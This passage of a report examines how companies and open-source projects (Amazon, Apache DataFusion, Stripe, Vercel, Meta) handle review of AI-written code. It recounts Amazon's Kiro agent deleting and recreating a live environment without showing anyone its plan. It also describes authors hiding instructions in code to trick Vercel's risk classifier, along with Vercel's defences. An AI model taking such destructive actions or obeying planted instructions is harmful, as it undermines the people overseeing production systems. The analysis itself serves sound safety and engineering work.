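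If the reset began in mid-March, its 90 days ended in mid-June. It is unclear whether Amazon then dropped the two-reviewer rule, extended it or replaced it with the automated safeguards Treadwell had promised, or whether outages became less frequent while it was in force. Amazon's later statements are more general. In July, its chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, told Fortune (2026) that AI coding tools make being able to review and check code more important. In October, a memo to Amazon's engineers, published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), urged any who had not yet adopted AI in their daily work to do so as soon as possible. It also warned against turning measures such as the number of code changes and reviews into targets. That warning also applies to two-person review, because two rubber-stamp approvals would satisfy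 the rule and count as two reviews.

### Would a reader have caught it?

A reviewer probably would have caught the problem behind the December outage. A plan to delete and recreate a live environment is short and much easier to judge than several hundred lines of plausible code, and an engineer who knew the system would see the danger at once. But Kiro was able to carry out the plan without showing it to anyone, so the quality of Amazon's reviewers made no difference.

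Narrower permissions would have been a more dependable protection. Amazon could let an agent edit the files that describe an environment but not delete the environment. An attempted deletion would then fail even if nobody was watching. When engineers need to replace a live environment, a second person could grant the extra permission for a limited time. Amazon's new rule of peer review for production access may work this way, but its short description doesn't specify whether the second person checks only who gets access or also what they, or their agent, intend to do with it.

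Amazon is right that the role's permissions would have let any tool cause the same outage, but an engineer with those permissions would probably have looked for a less drastic fix first. The outage required both an overly broad role and an agent that deleted a live system, so calling it user error does not rule out an AI error as well. The role still matters more for prevention, because Amazon can specify exactly what a role permits but not exactly what an agent will do.

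The incident with the outdated wiki is the hardest to judge. The change made sense according to the documentation, but the documentation was wrong. A reviewer who knew from experience how the system now worked might have objected, but one who checked the change against the same wiki, or asked the same AI tool about it, would have approved it. A second reviewer improves the odds of catching such a mistake only if that person knows something the first does not. It isn't known whether anyone reviewed this change.

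Amazon's own explanation suggests a different remedy, a staged rollout. If its systems let one engineer's mistake spread further than it should have, releasing the change in stages might have revealed the error while few shoppers could see the wrong delivery times. Last Week in AWS likewise argues that Amazon had too few safeguards to stop one person's bad information from causing a broad failure. Narrower permissions would have helped less here than in December, because nothing suggests that the engineer lacked the authority to make the change.

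On 5 March, somebody at Amazon deployed a change without using the existing approval process. A reviewer might have caught the fault, but requiring a second reviewer does not help if a change skips review altogether. Amazon lacked a gate that nobody could skip, such as a deployment system that rejects any change without an approved record. Such a gate needs a fast route for emergencies, or engineers will want a way around it during the next outage. The reset made Modeled Change Management compulsory for production changes to the 335 systems, but the reports do not make clear whether software enforced this or engineers were only told to comply. Managers could use the audits to see where teams had been bypassing the process, but only after the fact.

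AI may still have contributed indirectly to the 5 March outage. NDTV reports that AI had allowed Amazon's engineers to ship more code, which had caused problems in the usual review process. Engineers with more changes to ship have more reason to skip a slow approval, so the outage could have resulted from review falling behind even if a person wrote the whole change. This link is a guess, because the published accounts do not explain why the change bypassed approval.

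## Apache DataFusion and Stripe: keeping a human reader on every change

Amazon could order its engineers to find a second reviewer, but an open-source project has no such authority over the strangers who send it changes. Its maintainers, who look after the code and decide which changes to accept, do most of the reviewing. Apache DataFusion is an open-source query engine, software that works out how to answer a request for data and then retrieves the answer. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (2026), Andrew Lamb, one of its maintainers, explains how the project has tried to keep people reading its changes as agents produce more of them.

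DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request there each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Several others sent pull requests to more than 20 projects within 30 days, and Lamb doubts that any person paid much attention to so many.

### Cheap to open, slow to read

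Before coding agents, a newcomer had to learn DataFusion, the programming language Rust and the project's procedures to open a pull request. This work acted as an unintended filter. People who had spent days on a change usually cared about it, and Lamb felt the maintainers owed them a proper review.

If writing a prompt takes two minutes and reading the result takes 30, one person can create 15 hours of reading in an hour. The lead maintainer of Pydantic AI, a library for building AI agents, wrote in a post for Pydantic that the balance of effort between contributor and reviewer had "completely inverted". Developers merged about 25 million pull requests across GitHub in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by mid-2026, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*.

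Maintainers have coding agents too, so the extra pull requests give them little they couldn't produce themselves. Tim Saucer, who also works on DataFusion, received three AI-written pull requests for the same problem in one day and had to work out whether anyone had checked them. "I could have dropped that issue into an agent just as easily," he writes in *That pure AI contribution is not contributing much* (2026). Lamb often gets what look like unedited AI replies to his review comments within minutes. He is in effect steering an agent through a person who adds nothing, and he would rather run the agent himself.

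### What DataFusion changed

DataFusion now limits each contributor without write access to three open pull requests at a time, not counting drafts. GitHub (2026) introduced the setting for this in June, with a bypass list for people a project trusts. The limit reduces pull requests from the most prolific accounts and makes authors, rather than reviewers, decide which of their changes matter most. But it applies to each account separately, so four new accounts can still have 12 pull requests open between them. It also doesn't stop someone from sending one pull request to each of several hundred projects, a gap that GitHub acknowledges and is exploring ways to close.

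There is little evidence about what the limit should be. SciPy, a scientific computing library, chose seven open pull requests. In *SciPy limit the number of open PRs*, Evgeni reports no real friction and no significant benefit either. He suspects a tighter limit would work better, but says a limit of one feels unfriendly to a well-meaning occasional contributor.

The project also changed its AI policy to tell agents to open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight. This reduces the number of incoming pull requests only if agents read and obey the policy. When they don't, maintainers can cite it to close an unsupervised pull request without debating its merits.

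Maintainers have also become quicker to close other pull requests. A script identifies prolific authors who are probably putting little effort into each change, and maintainers close their pull requests if review comments go unanswered or the replies are plainly unedited agent output. This saves later rounds of review, though someone has already spent time on the first. Apache DataFusion's contributor guide also lets maintainers close a duplicate pull request if its author hasn't acknowledged the existing one. After 14 days without activity, software turns a pull request back into a draft if it has failing tests, conflicts with other changes or an unanswered request for changes. The author then has to fix it and mark it ready for review again.

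On some days in the autumn, automated tests took more than seven hours to start, because DataFusion shares computing capacity with other Apache Software Foundation projects. The main tests now run first in the contributor's fork, a personal copy of the repository, using the contributor's own GitHub allowance. This cut the wait on DataFusion's own repository back to minutes. The full set still runs in the merge queue, so a contributor can't get a change in by tampering with the tests in the fork. These changes don't reduce the amount reviewers have to read.

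Lamb now asks for changes much more often and insists that authors explain their work in their own words. This demands more of the reviewer at first, but it does the most to make changes easier to read, and it also helps anyone who has to understand the code later. In one case, he asked an author to read the long AI-written comments in the code and rewrite them, and the pull request shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. Another went from more than 1,200 lines of changes to 191, and it was much easier to see what the final version did.

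Lamb also reads pull requests that other maintainers have already approved, because he has noticed that some approvals seem to rest entirely on a coding agent's verdict. This happens even though the project is committed to human review, and catching these approvals takes up more of the already limited review time.

### Who gets read first

On 1 December the number of open pull requests was still climbing, and Lamb does not expect that to change. In the queueing model described earlier, this means that pull requests still arrive faster than people can deal with them, despite the new rules. The rules may have slowed the growth, but nobody knows how long the queue would be without them.

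The length of the queue is a poor measure of the rules' success, though. GitHub counts drafts as open, so turning an abandoned pull request into a draft gives reviewers less to review without shortening the list. The list could also keep growing while the most useful changes get reviewed sooner. Waiting times for regular contributors would be more informative. In October Lamb often took weeks to get back to them, and larger projects, such as improving how DataFusion orders the steps of a query, progressed more slowly than he wanted. He has not published later waiting times.

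Lamb used to put newcomers first, because the project needed programmers and teaching them was an investment. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), he reverses this. He now favours changes that another contributor has approved, and changes from people who use the software, have contributed before, or have a GitHub account more than a year old with a reasonable history elsewhere. These criteria are attractive mainly because they are quick to check, but most concern the author rather than the change. A student who has spent a month studying DataFusion and written a careful fix may meet none of them. Lamb admits that this creates a "chicken-and-egg problem" and trusts motivated newcomers to find a way around it.

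Saucer advises newcomers to write the description themselves, leave the agent's wrong turns visible in the change's history, and add comments showing reviewers where to look. These are reasonable signs of effort for now, but an agent could produce all of them if asked, and Saucer expects that AI prose may one day be indistinguishable from a person's. Newcomers could also reduce reviewers' workload, instead of adding to it, by reviewing other people's pull requests, which DataFusion's guide encourages.

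Some projects have gone further. MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, reports that the maintainers of tldraw and Flue refuse all pull requests from outsiders and use their own agents instead. This solves the volume problem, but it closes the route by which many maintainers joined their projects. Lamb thinks less is lost than it seems, because people now learn programming better from AI tools than from an overworked maintainer. However, learning from these tools doesn't give a newcomer any standing in the project.

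### Stripe's agents and the colleagues who review them

Stripe, a payments company, has far more AI-written changes to review than DataFusion and says that people review all of them. In *Minions*, published in February 2026, Stripe reported merging over a thousand pull requests a week that were written entirely by its in-house agents, called minions. It raised the figure to 1,300 in a second post. According to InfoQ (2026), a Stripe engineering manager repeated in March that people reviewed all the code.

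A run usually begins when an engineer tags the minion in a Slack conversation about a task, such as fixing a test that fails at random. The minion gets its own machine, cut off from the internet, customer data and payment systems. It can't delete a live system there the way Amazon's Kiro did, so it can work without asking permission at each step. Stripe's software alternates between letting the agent write code and running fixed steps that the agent can't skip, such as checks for common errors. It then runs the relevant tests from a collection of more than three million. If some fail and have no automatic fix, the agent gets one more attempt, and after a second round of tests the work goes back to the engineer.

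That engineer checks the result first and, if it is wrong, can give the minion further instructions or finish the job by hand. Once it looks right, the engineer opens the pull request and asks a colleague to review it. Each change should therefore have two human readers, one of whom knows why it is needed.

This is the biggest difference from DataFusion, where the person behind a pull request may have no use for the change. At Stripe, an engineer who passes on unread code wastes the time of a colleague who will remember it. *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs* (ezyang, 2026) similarly distinguishes teammates, with whom a reviewer has a lasting relationship, from outsiders who may send one change and never return.

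Stripe also has many more people to share the reading. If each review took 15 minutes, 1,300 pull requests a week would take 65 hours of reading every working day. That is about four minutes each for a thousand engineers (a number chosen only for illustration), or six and a half hours each for ten maintainers. The engineers who start Stripe's agents also review the changes, so hiring more of them adds reviewers as well as pull requests, but a popular open-source project can gain a thousand contributors without gaining a maintainer to review their work.

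Stripe's posts don't show how good the reviews are, because they include no review times or defect counts. They also serve as recruitment advertising. At the company that He and colleagues studied, silent approvals became more common as the volume rose. Stripe's arrangement makes careful reading possible, but showing that it happens would require data on reviewers' behaviour.

### Code that passes its tests but should not be merged

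Reading every change is worthwhile only if readers find problems that tests miss, and Lamb says they do. Much of the AI-written code he sees works as intended but solves the wrong problem, solves one that no user has, or treats a symptom and leaves the cause. For instance, DataFusion received a series of patches that each added a special case for one kind of nested query. Each patch fixed its case but introduced several bugs that gave wrong results elsewhere, so the maintainers stopped accepting them and began designing a general solution. Lamb concedes that human-written pull requests often have the same faults.

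METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested the more general claim in a study published in March 2026. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Automated tests decide whether an AI system's proposed code change, or patch, counts as a solution. METR asked four active maintainers from three of those projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 patches by five AI models as if deciding whether to merge them. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR added 31 failed patches to check whether the tests were rejecting good work, and found that they rarely were. It did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

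The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted 68% of them. METR used this rate as the baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers than under the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

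Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, problems that a company could largely leave to an AI reviewer. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the problem, and these are much stronger evidence for a careful second look. The study could not test Lamb's complaint about pull requests that solve problems nobody has, because every task came from an issue that the project had chosen to fix. In that respect, METR's figures probably understate how many unsolicited pull requests a maintainer would turn down.

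In other respects they understate what the models can do. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to feedback. METR explicitly does not claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards, and thinks better prompting might fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, which is now far behind the best. The baseline also somewhat weakens the case for human review. If maintainers reject a third of the changes their own projects once accepted, whether a change gets in depends a good deal on who reviews it.

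Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, launched a more current test, FrontierCode, in June 2026 to measure whether a maintainer would merge an AI system's work. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the grading criteria, and a solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Some criteria test whether the agent works out what the request left unsaid. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, a thorough agent should fix both.

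Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A solution that meets every essential criterion can still lose points on the others, so these scores are not merge rates. If all tasks count equally, Fable 5.2 met every essential criterion on at least 49.1% of them, and possibly on many more. But even the best models fall well short of what these maintainers want.

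### The case that better models will fix this

Scores on such tests have been rising quickly. The Decoder reports that on the first version of FrontierCode, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and Fable 5, released in June, scored 29.3%, more than double. Cognition made the October version harder, so its scores can't be compared directly with these. If models keep improving at anything like this rate, many of the faults that METR's maintainers found will become rare, and people will spend more of their reading time confirming that nothing is wrong.

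Some programmers think that point has already come. *PR review when everyone has LLMs* (2026) takes this view seriously, partly because antirez, the creator of the Redis database, has argued for it. The essay concludes that developers still need some connection to the code, at least in 2026, though Lamb allows that human review may eventually become old-fashioned.

Human reviewers are not a perfect standard for judging agents, either. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and checking often revealed subtle flaws in the merged version. An AI agent once found a security hole that the project's reviewers had missed.

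Better models should therefore reduce the need for people to check every line for bugs, but they will help less with pull requests that nobody needed. Lamb gives the example of someone who tells an agent to find and fix bugs in open-source projects. A stronger agent would find more bugs and send DataFusion's maintainers more correct fixes, but many would be for situations that no user has met, and each would add code that somebody has to maintain.

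An agent could learn to judge some of this from a project's discussions and plans, but the maintainers would still have to decide what they want DataFusion to become. They can often decide that from a short description of the problem, before there are 1,200 lines of code to read. Stripe's engineers do something similar when they choose which tasks to give a minion. DataFusion can't make strangers ask before they write code, so its maintainers often don't get to decide until the finished code is in the queue.

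## Vercel: letting low-risk changes skip human review

Stripe and DataFusion want a person to read every change, but Vercel has dropped that requirement for changes it considers low-risk. Vercel hosts websites and maintains Next.js, a widely used framework for building them. In *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) describe how the company tested the new policy before adopting it, and they give far more figures than most companies do. Taylor is Vercel's head of governance, risk and compliance. Vercel sells some of the AI tools it used, so it stood to gain from a good result.

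Vercel ran the trial in one large repository that holds its marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow, dashboards and internal tools. The repository receives more than 400 pull requests each week, and every one used to need a person's approval. Changes were merged an average of 29 hours after their authors marked them ready for review.

Reviewers gave 52% of approvals without a comment and 18% in under five minutes, which Phamous and colleagues count as rubber-stamping. They conclude that under the old rule, "mandatory review was already theater". They separate agreeing on what to build from verifying that it works, and argue that most changes to a mature product need only verification, which AI handles well.

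The figures don't quite support that verdict, since a small, correct change needs no comment. After Vercel made review optional for low-risk changes, colleagues still reviewed 43% of them, and 70% of those reviews had no comments either. Some colleagues may have reviewed out of habit, but the figures suggest that people often choose to read a change and find nothing wrong.

### How the classifier sorts changes

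For each pull request, Vercel's software gives Google's Gemini model the title, the description and the diff, meaning the lines added and removed. Gemini must first quote lines from the diff as evidence, then give a rationale, list what changed, and finally label the change high-risk or low-risk. The order matters because a language model writes each part based on what it has already written. If the label came first, the model could base it on a title such as "small styling fix" and then find quotations to match.

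Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure count as high-risk. Low-risk changes include styling, tests, documentation, refactoring and features that are still switched off for users. The faulty firewall rule from the earlier example is only one line long, but a person should review it because it changes infrastructure.

Vercel tuned the classifier to err towards the high-risk label, because an unnecessary review does less harm than letting risky code through unread. It labels 93% of data integrity changes and 92% of security changes high-risk, against 0.2% of styling changes and 0.4% of documentation changes. The other 8% of security changes get a low label, so in a hypothetical repository with 20 security changes a week, one or two of them could skip review. The classifier also defaults to low when it finds no evidence of risk in the diff, so it may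 miss risks that come from how the new lines interact with code elsewhere.

Two fixed rules override the model. A pull request that touches 100 or more files always counts as high-risk, and any change to files protected through CODEOWNERS needs a person's approval. The second rule is probably more valuable, because a dangerous change can be very small. If the model fails or returns unusable output, the pull request goes to a human reviewer.

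An author could also try to trick the model by hiding instructions in the code. Vercel removes invisible characters that could carry such instructions and never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors. The model can't run code or open files, and can only choose between the two labels. Each time Vercel deploys the classifier, it runs three simulated attacks, all of which must fail. Phamous and colleagues say a successful attack would, at worst, get one low-risk change approved automatically. This understates the danger, because an attacker would aim to get a high-risk change labelled low-risk. They acknowledge that no defence is certain, and cite research in which attackers got past 12 published defences at least 71% of the time.

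The classifier estimates how much harm a change could do, and its description includes no step that checks whether the change is correct. A change rated low-risk can still contain a bug. If that change skips review, only the automated tests and whatever reading the author has done can catch the bug before it merges. If an agent wrote the code and the author didn't read it, the code merges without anyone having read it.

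### Three phases and three stopping rules

In the first phase, the classifier labelled every pull request but the labels had no effect. Vercel compared them with its own judgement of the risk and spent about three weeks adjusting the prompt. In the second phase, Vercel's agent posted each label and its rationale as a comment, with a link for engineers to report a mistake. Vercel added confirmed mistakes to the examples it uses to test the classifier. In the third phase, the agent began approving low-risk changes, and its approval satisfied branch protection without a human reviewer. Authors could still ask for a human review.

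This is a sensible order, because mistakes in the first two phases do almost no harm. Vercel also decided in advance to end the trial if the revert rate rose above 5.1%, if there were more than 7.2 rollbacks a week, or if the team turned against it. The two numerical limits were meant to be three times the normal level. The normal revert rate was 1.7% across all changes, including risky ones. Among low-risk changes that people reviewed during the trial, it was only 0.39%, so the changes that skipped review could have been reverted 13 times as often before reaching the limit. The rollback limit implies a normal level of 2.4 a week, although the normal level in the results is 2.8. These rules could have caught a disaster, but probably not a moderate decline in quality.

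### Faster merges and quicker reviews of risky changes

Vercel reports these changes from before the trial:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to merge | 29 hours | 10.9 hours |
| Time to first review, large high-risk changes | 24.7 hours | 9.0 hours |
| Pull requests per reviewer per week | 13 | just over 5 |
| Pull requests per active author per week | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| High-risk changes rubber-stamped | 12.4% | 11.9% |
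| Reviews raising a security concern | 6.3% | 27.2% |
| Rollbacks per week | 2.8 | 1.9 |

The average time to merge fell by 62%, but most authors had probably been waiting far less than 29 hours. During the trial, the median low-risk change took 2.3 hours with a review and half an hour without one. A minority of very slow reviews must have pulled the average up. Skipping review helped most among the slowest tenth of changes, where the gap between the two groups was 58 hours.

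The busiest period for merging also moved from mid-afternoon to between 6 and 10 p.m. Pacific time, and the share of merges at weekends rose by 6.3 percentage points. Phamous and colleagues see this as a benefit because engineers can merge when their work is finished. But it also means more changes go in when fewer colleagues are around to notice a fault.

The evidence that people now review risky changes more carefully is mixed. They start sooner and raise security concerns far more often. But the agent now posts comments explaining why a change is risky, which could account for part of the rise in security concerns even if reviewers aren't reading more closely. The rubber-stamp rate for high-risk changes barely moved, although reviewers had less than half as many pull requests to read. If overload were the main cause of rubber-stamping, we would expect a larger fall.

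The 58% in the title also seems inconsistent with the trial's counts. Authors skipped review for 671 low-risk changes and had another 513 reviewed, so 57% of low-risk changes skipped review. High-risk changes can't skip review, so the share of all changes that skipped it over the same period must be lower than 57%. The 58% may come from a later period or be a share of low-risk changes only.

### What zero reverts out of 671 can prove

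Vercel reverted none of the 671 changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that people reviewed. Phamous and colleagues conclude that skipping review "made no measurable difference". That is true, but the trial was too small to measure much of a difference.

At the reviewed group's rate, Vercel would have expected 2.6 reverts among the 671, and would have seen none about 7% of the time by chance. That rate is very uncertain because it is based on only two reverts. If the two groups were equally safe, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group 19% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the unreviewed group's rate to the reviewed group's runs from zero to about four. Skipping review might therefore have prevented reverts, made no difference, or made them up to about four times as common.

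The groups also differed from the start, because authors chose which changes skipped review. Engineers have more reason to ask for a review when they are unsure about a change than when they are fixing a spelling mistake, so we would expect more reverts in the reviewed group even if review had no effect. This choice also affects the comparison of merge times, since authors in a hurry are more likely to skip review.

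Random assignment would fix this, but it would take a long time. If Vercel sent a random half of its low-risk changes to compulsory review, it would need about 5,800 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the revert rate from 0.4% to 0.8%. At 400 changes a week, that would take almost seven months, even if every change were low-risk.

Vercel has better support for the more modest claim that authors seldom had to undo the low-risk changes they chose to merge without review. It calculates that the true revert rate for changes that skipped review is unlikely to exceed 0.6%, below the 1% it considers safe.

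But reverts miss faults that nobody notices or that somebody corrects with another change. Several of Vercel's low-risk categories are likely to produce faults that appear late or never lead to a revert. A feature that is switched off can't break anything until someone turns it on, perhaps months later. A poor refactoring makes the code harder to understand but leaves the product working. If a weakened test lets a later bug through, Vercel would revert the change that introduced the bug, not the one that weakened the test.

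### The change that both gates handled

Phamous and colleagues report that one rollback during the trial involved an incident. A change to the rules that redirect visitors from one web address to another caused it. The classifier had labelled the change high-risk, but a person reviewed and approved it.

This slightly overstates how well the classifier did. It correctly sent the change to human review, but it labels whole categories of changes high-risk, and most of them are presumably fine. The label gave the reviewer a reason to be careful but didn't identify the fault. Human review should have stopped this change but didn't. It isn't known whether the reviewer read the change closely and missed the problem or barely looked at it.

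The incident shows a weakness in risk routing, which relies on human approval to make risky changes much safer, though one incident can't show how often either gate fails. Vercel's high-risk changes still depend on the kind of approval that failed here. A staged rollout might have limited the damage whatever the reviewer did.

### Assembled and Intercom

Assembled's automated reviewer, which eased the backlog described earlier, examines the code rather than only labeling its risk. Wang explains that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code each review a pull request separately, and a third AI system reads both reviews and decides whether to approve. The system rejects changes of 1,000 lines or more and any change to authentication, billing or permissions, and it requires evidence that the change works, such as a screenshot or a test result. Each attempt costs about $3.57, compared with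 roughly five cents for Vercel's classifier, because a review involves much more work.

In the three weeks after the full launch, 43% of Assembled's merges had automatic approval, and the revert rate stayed at 0.8%. Wang also found that engineers split up large changes and wrote better descriptions to meet the approval policy. But he warns that if a policy were too loose, people would send work through it to avoid close review. Assembled therefore tracks who uses the reviewer most and talks to them, partly to find out whether they are gaming it. Engineers at Vercel have a similar incentive to split changes or describe them in a way that earns a low-risk label.

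Intercom, which makes customer service software, is more cautious about automatic approval. According to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*, agents do most of the work on over 93% of its pull requests, but only about 19% merge without a human reviewer. Separate AI systems check whether the description makes sense, whether the code matches it, whether the logic is right and whether the change is safe. In a test on old pull requests, the AI reviewer objected to a harmless-looking one-line wording change. The engineers assumed the objection was a mistake, then found that the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. Vercel's classifier would very likely have labelled such a change low-risk, with good reason, but it would not have found the error.

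Intercom's evidence that automatic approval is safe is weaker than the system's design. It reverted none of the just over 100 changes in its pilot, but at a revert rate of 0.5% it should have expected only about half a revert. It also reports that it reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of those written by people. This comparison groups changes by who wrote them rather than who approved them. Since agents contribute to almost all of Intercom's code and automatic approval covers less than a fifth, people must have approved much of the AI-written code included in the 0.53% figure. The few changes that people still write themselves may also be unusually difficult.

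### Whether a machine can be the second person

Many companies need to show customers or auditors that no employee can change their software alone. If an engineer submits a change and software approves it, only one person may have been involved.

Vercel's customers might look for this assurance in a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor's assessment of a company's controls, such as those for security. Phamous and colleagues argue that compliance frameworks require a well-defined process for managing changes, "not specifically manual peer review". They add that the new process leaves a better record. More than half of the old approvals contained no explanation, while every pull request now has a written risk assessment. An auditor would find that record useful, but it explains why nobody needed to review the change and isn't evidence that somebody checked it.

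The wording of SOC 2 largely supports Vercel. The main criterion on changes, CC8.1, requires a company to authorise, document, test and approve them, according to Openlane's *SOC2 Framework Details*. The criterion doesn't mention a second person, or any person. Cloudaware's *CC8.1-8 Approves System Changes* gives one of the accompanying "points of focus" as "a process is in place to approve system changes prior to implementation".

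Other parts of the criteria suggest involving a second person. Under criterion CC6.3, on access, companies should consider segregation of duties, dividing a sensitive task so that nobody controls all of it. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which publishes the criteria, revised the points of focus in 2022. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* explains that they now stress segregation of duties in managing changes, so that nobody can approve or test their own work. However, AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) states that an assessment need not cover every point of focus. Drata, which sells compliance software, notes that the 2022 revision left the criteria unchanged.

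Auditors may expect more than the text requires. *Independent Code Review (systematically enforced segregation of duties)*, from the audit firm Sensiba, describes segregation of duties as ensuring that "at least two individuals are involved in every code change". It lists compulsory peer review as one way to achieve this and preventing developers from releasing their own code as another. A company also has to follow the controls it has described to its auditor. If its policy requires a colleague to review every change, the company needs to rewrite the policy before software replaces that review.

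Vercel says it remained SOC 2 compliant throughout the trial, but does not mention an auditor's view of the new process. Intercom consulted its auditor, Schellman, before expanding automatic approval, and says it worked with the firm to confirm that the process met its requirements. Consulting the auditor first is safer, because SOC 2's wording leaves the auditor considerable room for judgement.

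The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which covers companies that handle card data, is more specific. WithPCI's *Bespoke and custom software is reviewed prior to being released into production* reproduces the rule on searching new code for security flaws, which explicitly allows manual review, automated review or both. If a company chooses manual review, the reviewer must be someone other than the author and management must approve the result, according to WithPCI's *If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*. So an AI reviewer could satisfy this rule without a second person or a manager's approval.

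But finding flaws and approving a release are separate requirements. WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.1* includes "documented change approval by authorized parties" for every change to production. The word "parties" might cover software, although the accompanying guidance refers to individuals with suitable authority and knowledge. WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.4* separates roles between development and production so that two people would have to collude to hide fraud or theft. A company that relied on an AI reviewer alone would have a good argument that it met the code review requirement, but a much weaker argument that it met the approval requirement. The approval requirement also covers firewall changes, so the faulty firewall rule in the earlier example would need an authorised approver at any company subject to the standard.

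SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a voluntary framework for showing that nobody has tampered with software, gives the clearest answer. SLSA's *Source* sets four levels for managing code, and only Level 4 requires review. At that level, two "trusted persons", defined as humans, must agree to every change to a protected branch, so approval from one engineer and an AI reviewer isn't enough. A company that counts Copilot's approval could satisfy its approval rule on GitHub and still fail Level 4.

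SLSA allows a company to let a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot, which updates the outside software a project uses, merge changes that two people have not reviewed. This exception is listed under robots' contributions, so it seems to be meant for changes the robot makes itself. Using it for a robot that approves engineers' changes would go well beyond that and defeat the purpose of Level 4. Some companies avoid the problem by keeping human review for code that outside rules cover. Anthropic, for instance, reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code", according to Clinton in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*.

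SLSA's definition of a trusted robot requires that no one person can influence the robot's identity or code, which is a useful standard even for companies that don't need Level 4. By that standard, an AI reviewer provides little protection against a dishonest engineer who can edit its instructions, because the engineer could loosen them and then submit a change that the original instructions would have blocked. Vercel's classifier would have this weakness if one engineer could alter its prompt. Listing the prompt in CODEOWNERS, and requiring approval from an owner other than the author, would ensure that a second person reviews any change to what the classifier may approve.

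## Meta: merging low-risk changes automatically

Meta used to have the same rule as Vercel. Meta (2022) stated that "every diff must be reviewed, without exception" (a diff is Meta's term for a pull request). By May 2026, however, its RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) system had merged more than 331,000 changes without waiting for a human reviewer.

Over a year, the lines of code in each change merged by a person at Meta rose by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Meta attributes more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer now gives colleagues about three times as many lines to read as a year earlier. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has been falling, as the queue model described earlier would predict.

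RADAR is a form of risk routing, like the classifier that Phamous and colleagues built at Vercel, but it has many more stages. It checks where a change came from, applies fixed rules, estimates the risk, has an AI reviewer read the code, and looks at the test results. If a bot made the change, RADAR then waits so that a person can still object.

### Where a change comes from

Some of Meta's changes come from codemods, programs that make the same kind of edit in many places, such as renaming a function in thousands of files. If a codemod follows fixed rules, engineers can review the program once and give its output blanket approval. Its changes then skip the risk score and the AI reviewer. Reading each similar edit would add little, although a fixed rule can still make a wrong edit in a file its author did not anticipate.

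Other codemods use AI to make the edits. Their output can differ from one file to the next, so approving the setup is not enough, and RADAR examines each change.

Meta also has a system called RACER, in which agents follow runbooks, which are reusable templates for tasks such as removing unused code. RADAR limits each runbook to between 10 and 2,000 changes per day, based on the runbook's record over the past 60 days.

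A sixty-day record is strong evidence about a template only if the template makes many changes. At 10 changes a day, it makes 600 in that time. Even if engineers reverted none of them, the true revert rate could be as high as 0.5%, because the upper 95% confidence limit with no reverts is roughly three divided by the number of changes. At 2,000 changes a day, the limit would be 0.0025%. Either record becomes less informative if someone replaces the AI model that carries out the template. The daily cap helps in that case by limiting how many bad changes a template can merge before anyone notices.

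People's changes have no such cap, but RADAR does check who the author is:

| Source | What Meta checks about the source | Risk score and AI review of each change | Daily cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed codemod | The codemod itself | No | No |
| AI codemod | Its configuration | Yes | No |
| Agent template | Its approval and 60-day record | Yes | Yes |
| Human author | Job, on-call team and, for interns, time at Meta | Yes | No |

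An engineer who has an agent write some code and then submits it personally seems to count as a human author. Meta's engineers acknowledge that AI assistance blurs the boundary between human and AI authorship.

### From eligibility to the waiting period

Changes from AI codemods and agent templates must first satisfy fixed rules. RADAR sends a change to a person if it belongs to an open-source project, needs additional reviewers, or touches code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on corporate financial reporting. Meta also admits only automated sources with a record of safe merges, few reverts and uncontroversial changes.

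RADAR then checks the Diff Risk Score, a machine-learned estimate of how likely a change is to cause an incident. Each part of the company chooses its own cut-off. One organisation, which Meta calls OrgA, accepts the safest 50% of changes from templates it trusts and the safest 20% from other AI bots. But Meta also says OrgA effectively bypasses the score for bots and relies on the AI reviewer, so the score may matter less there than the cut-offs suggest.

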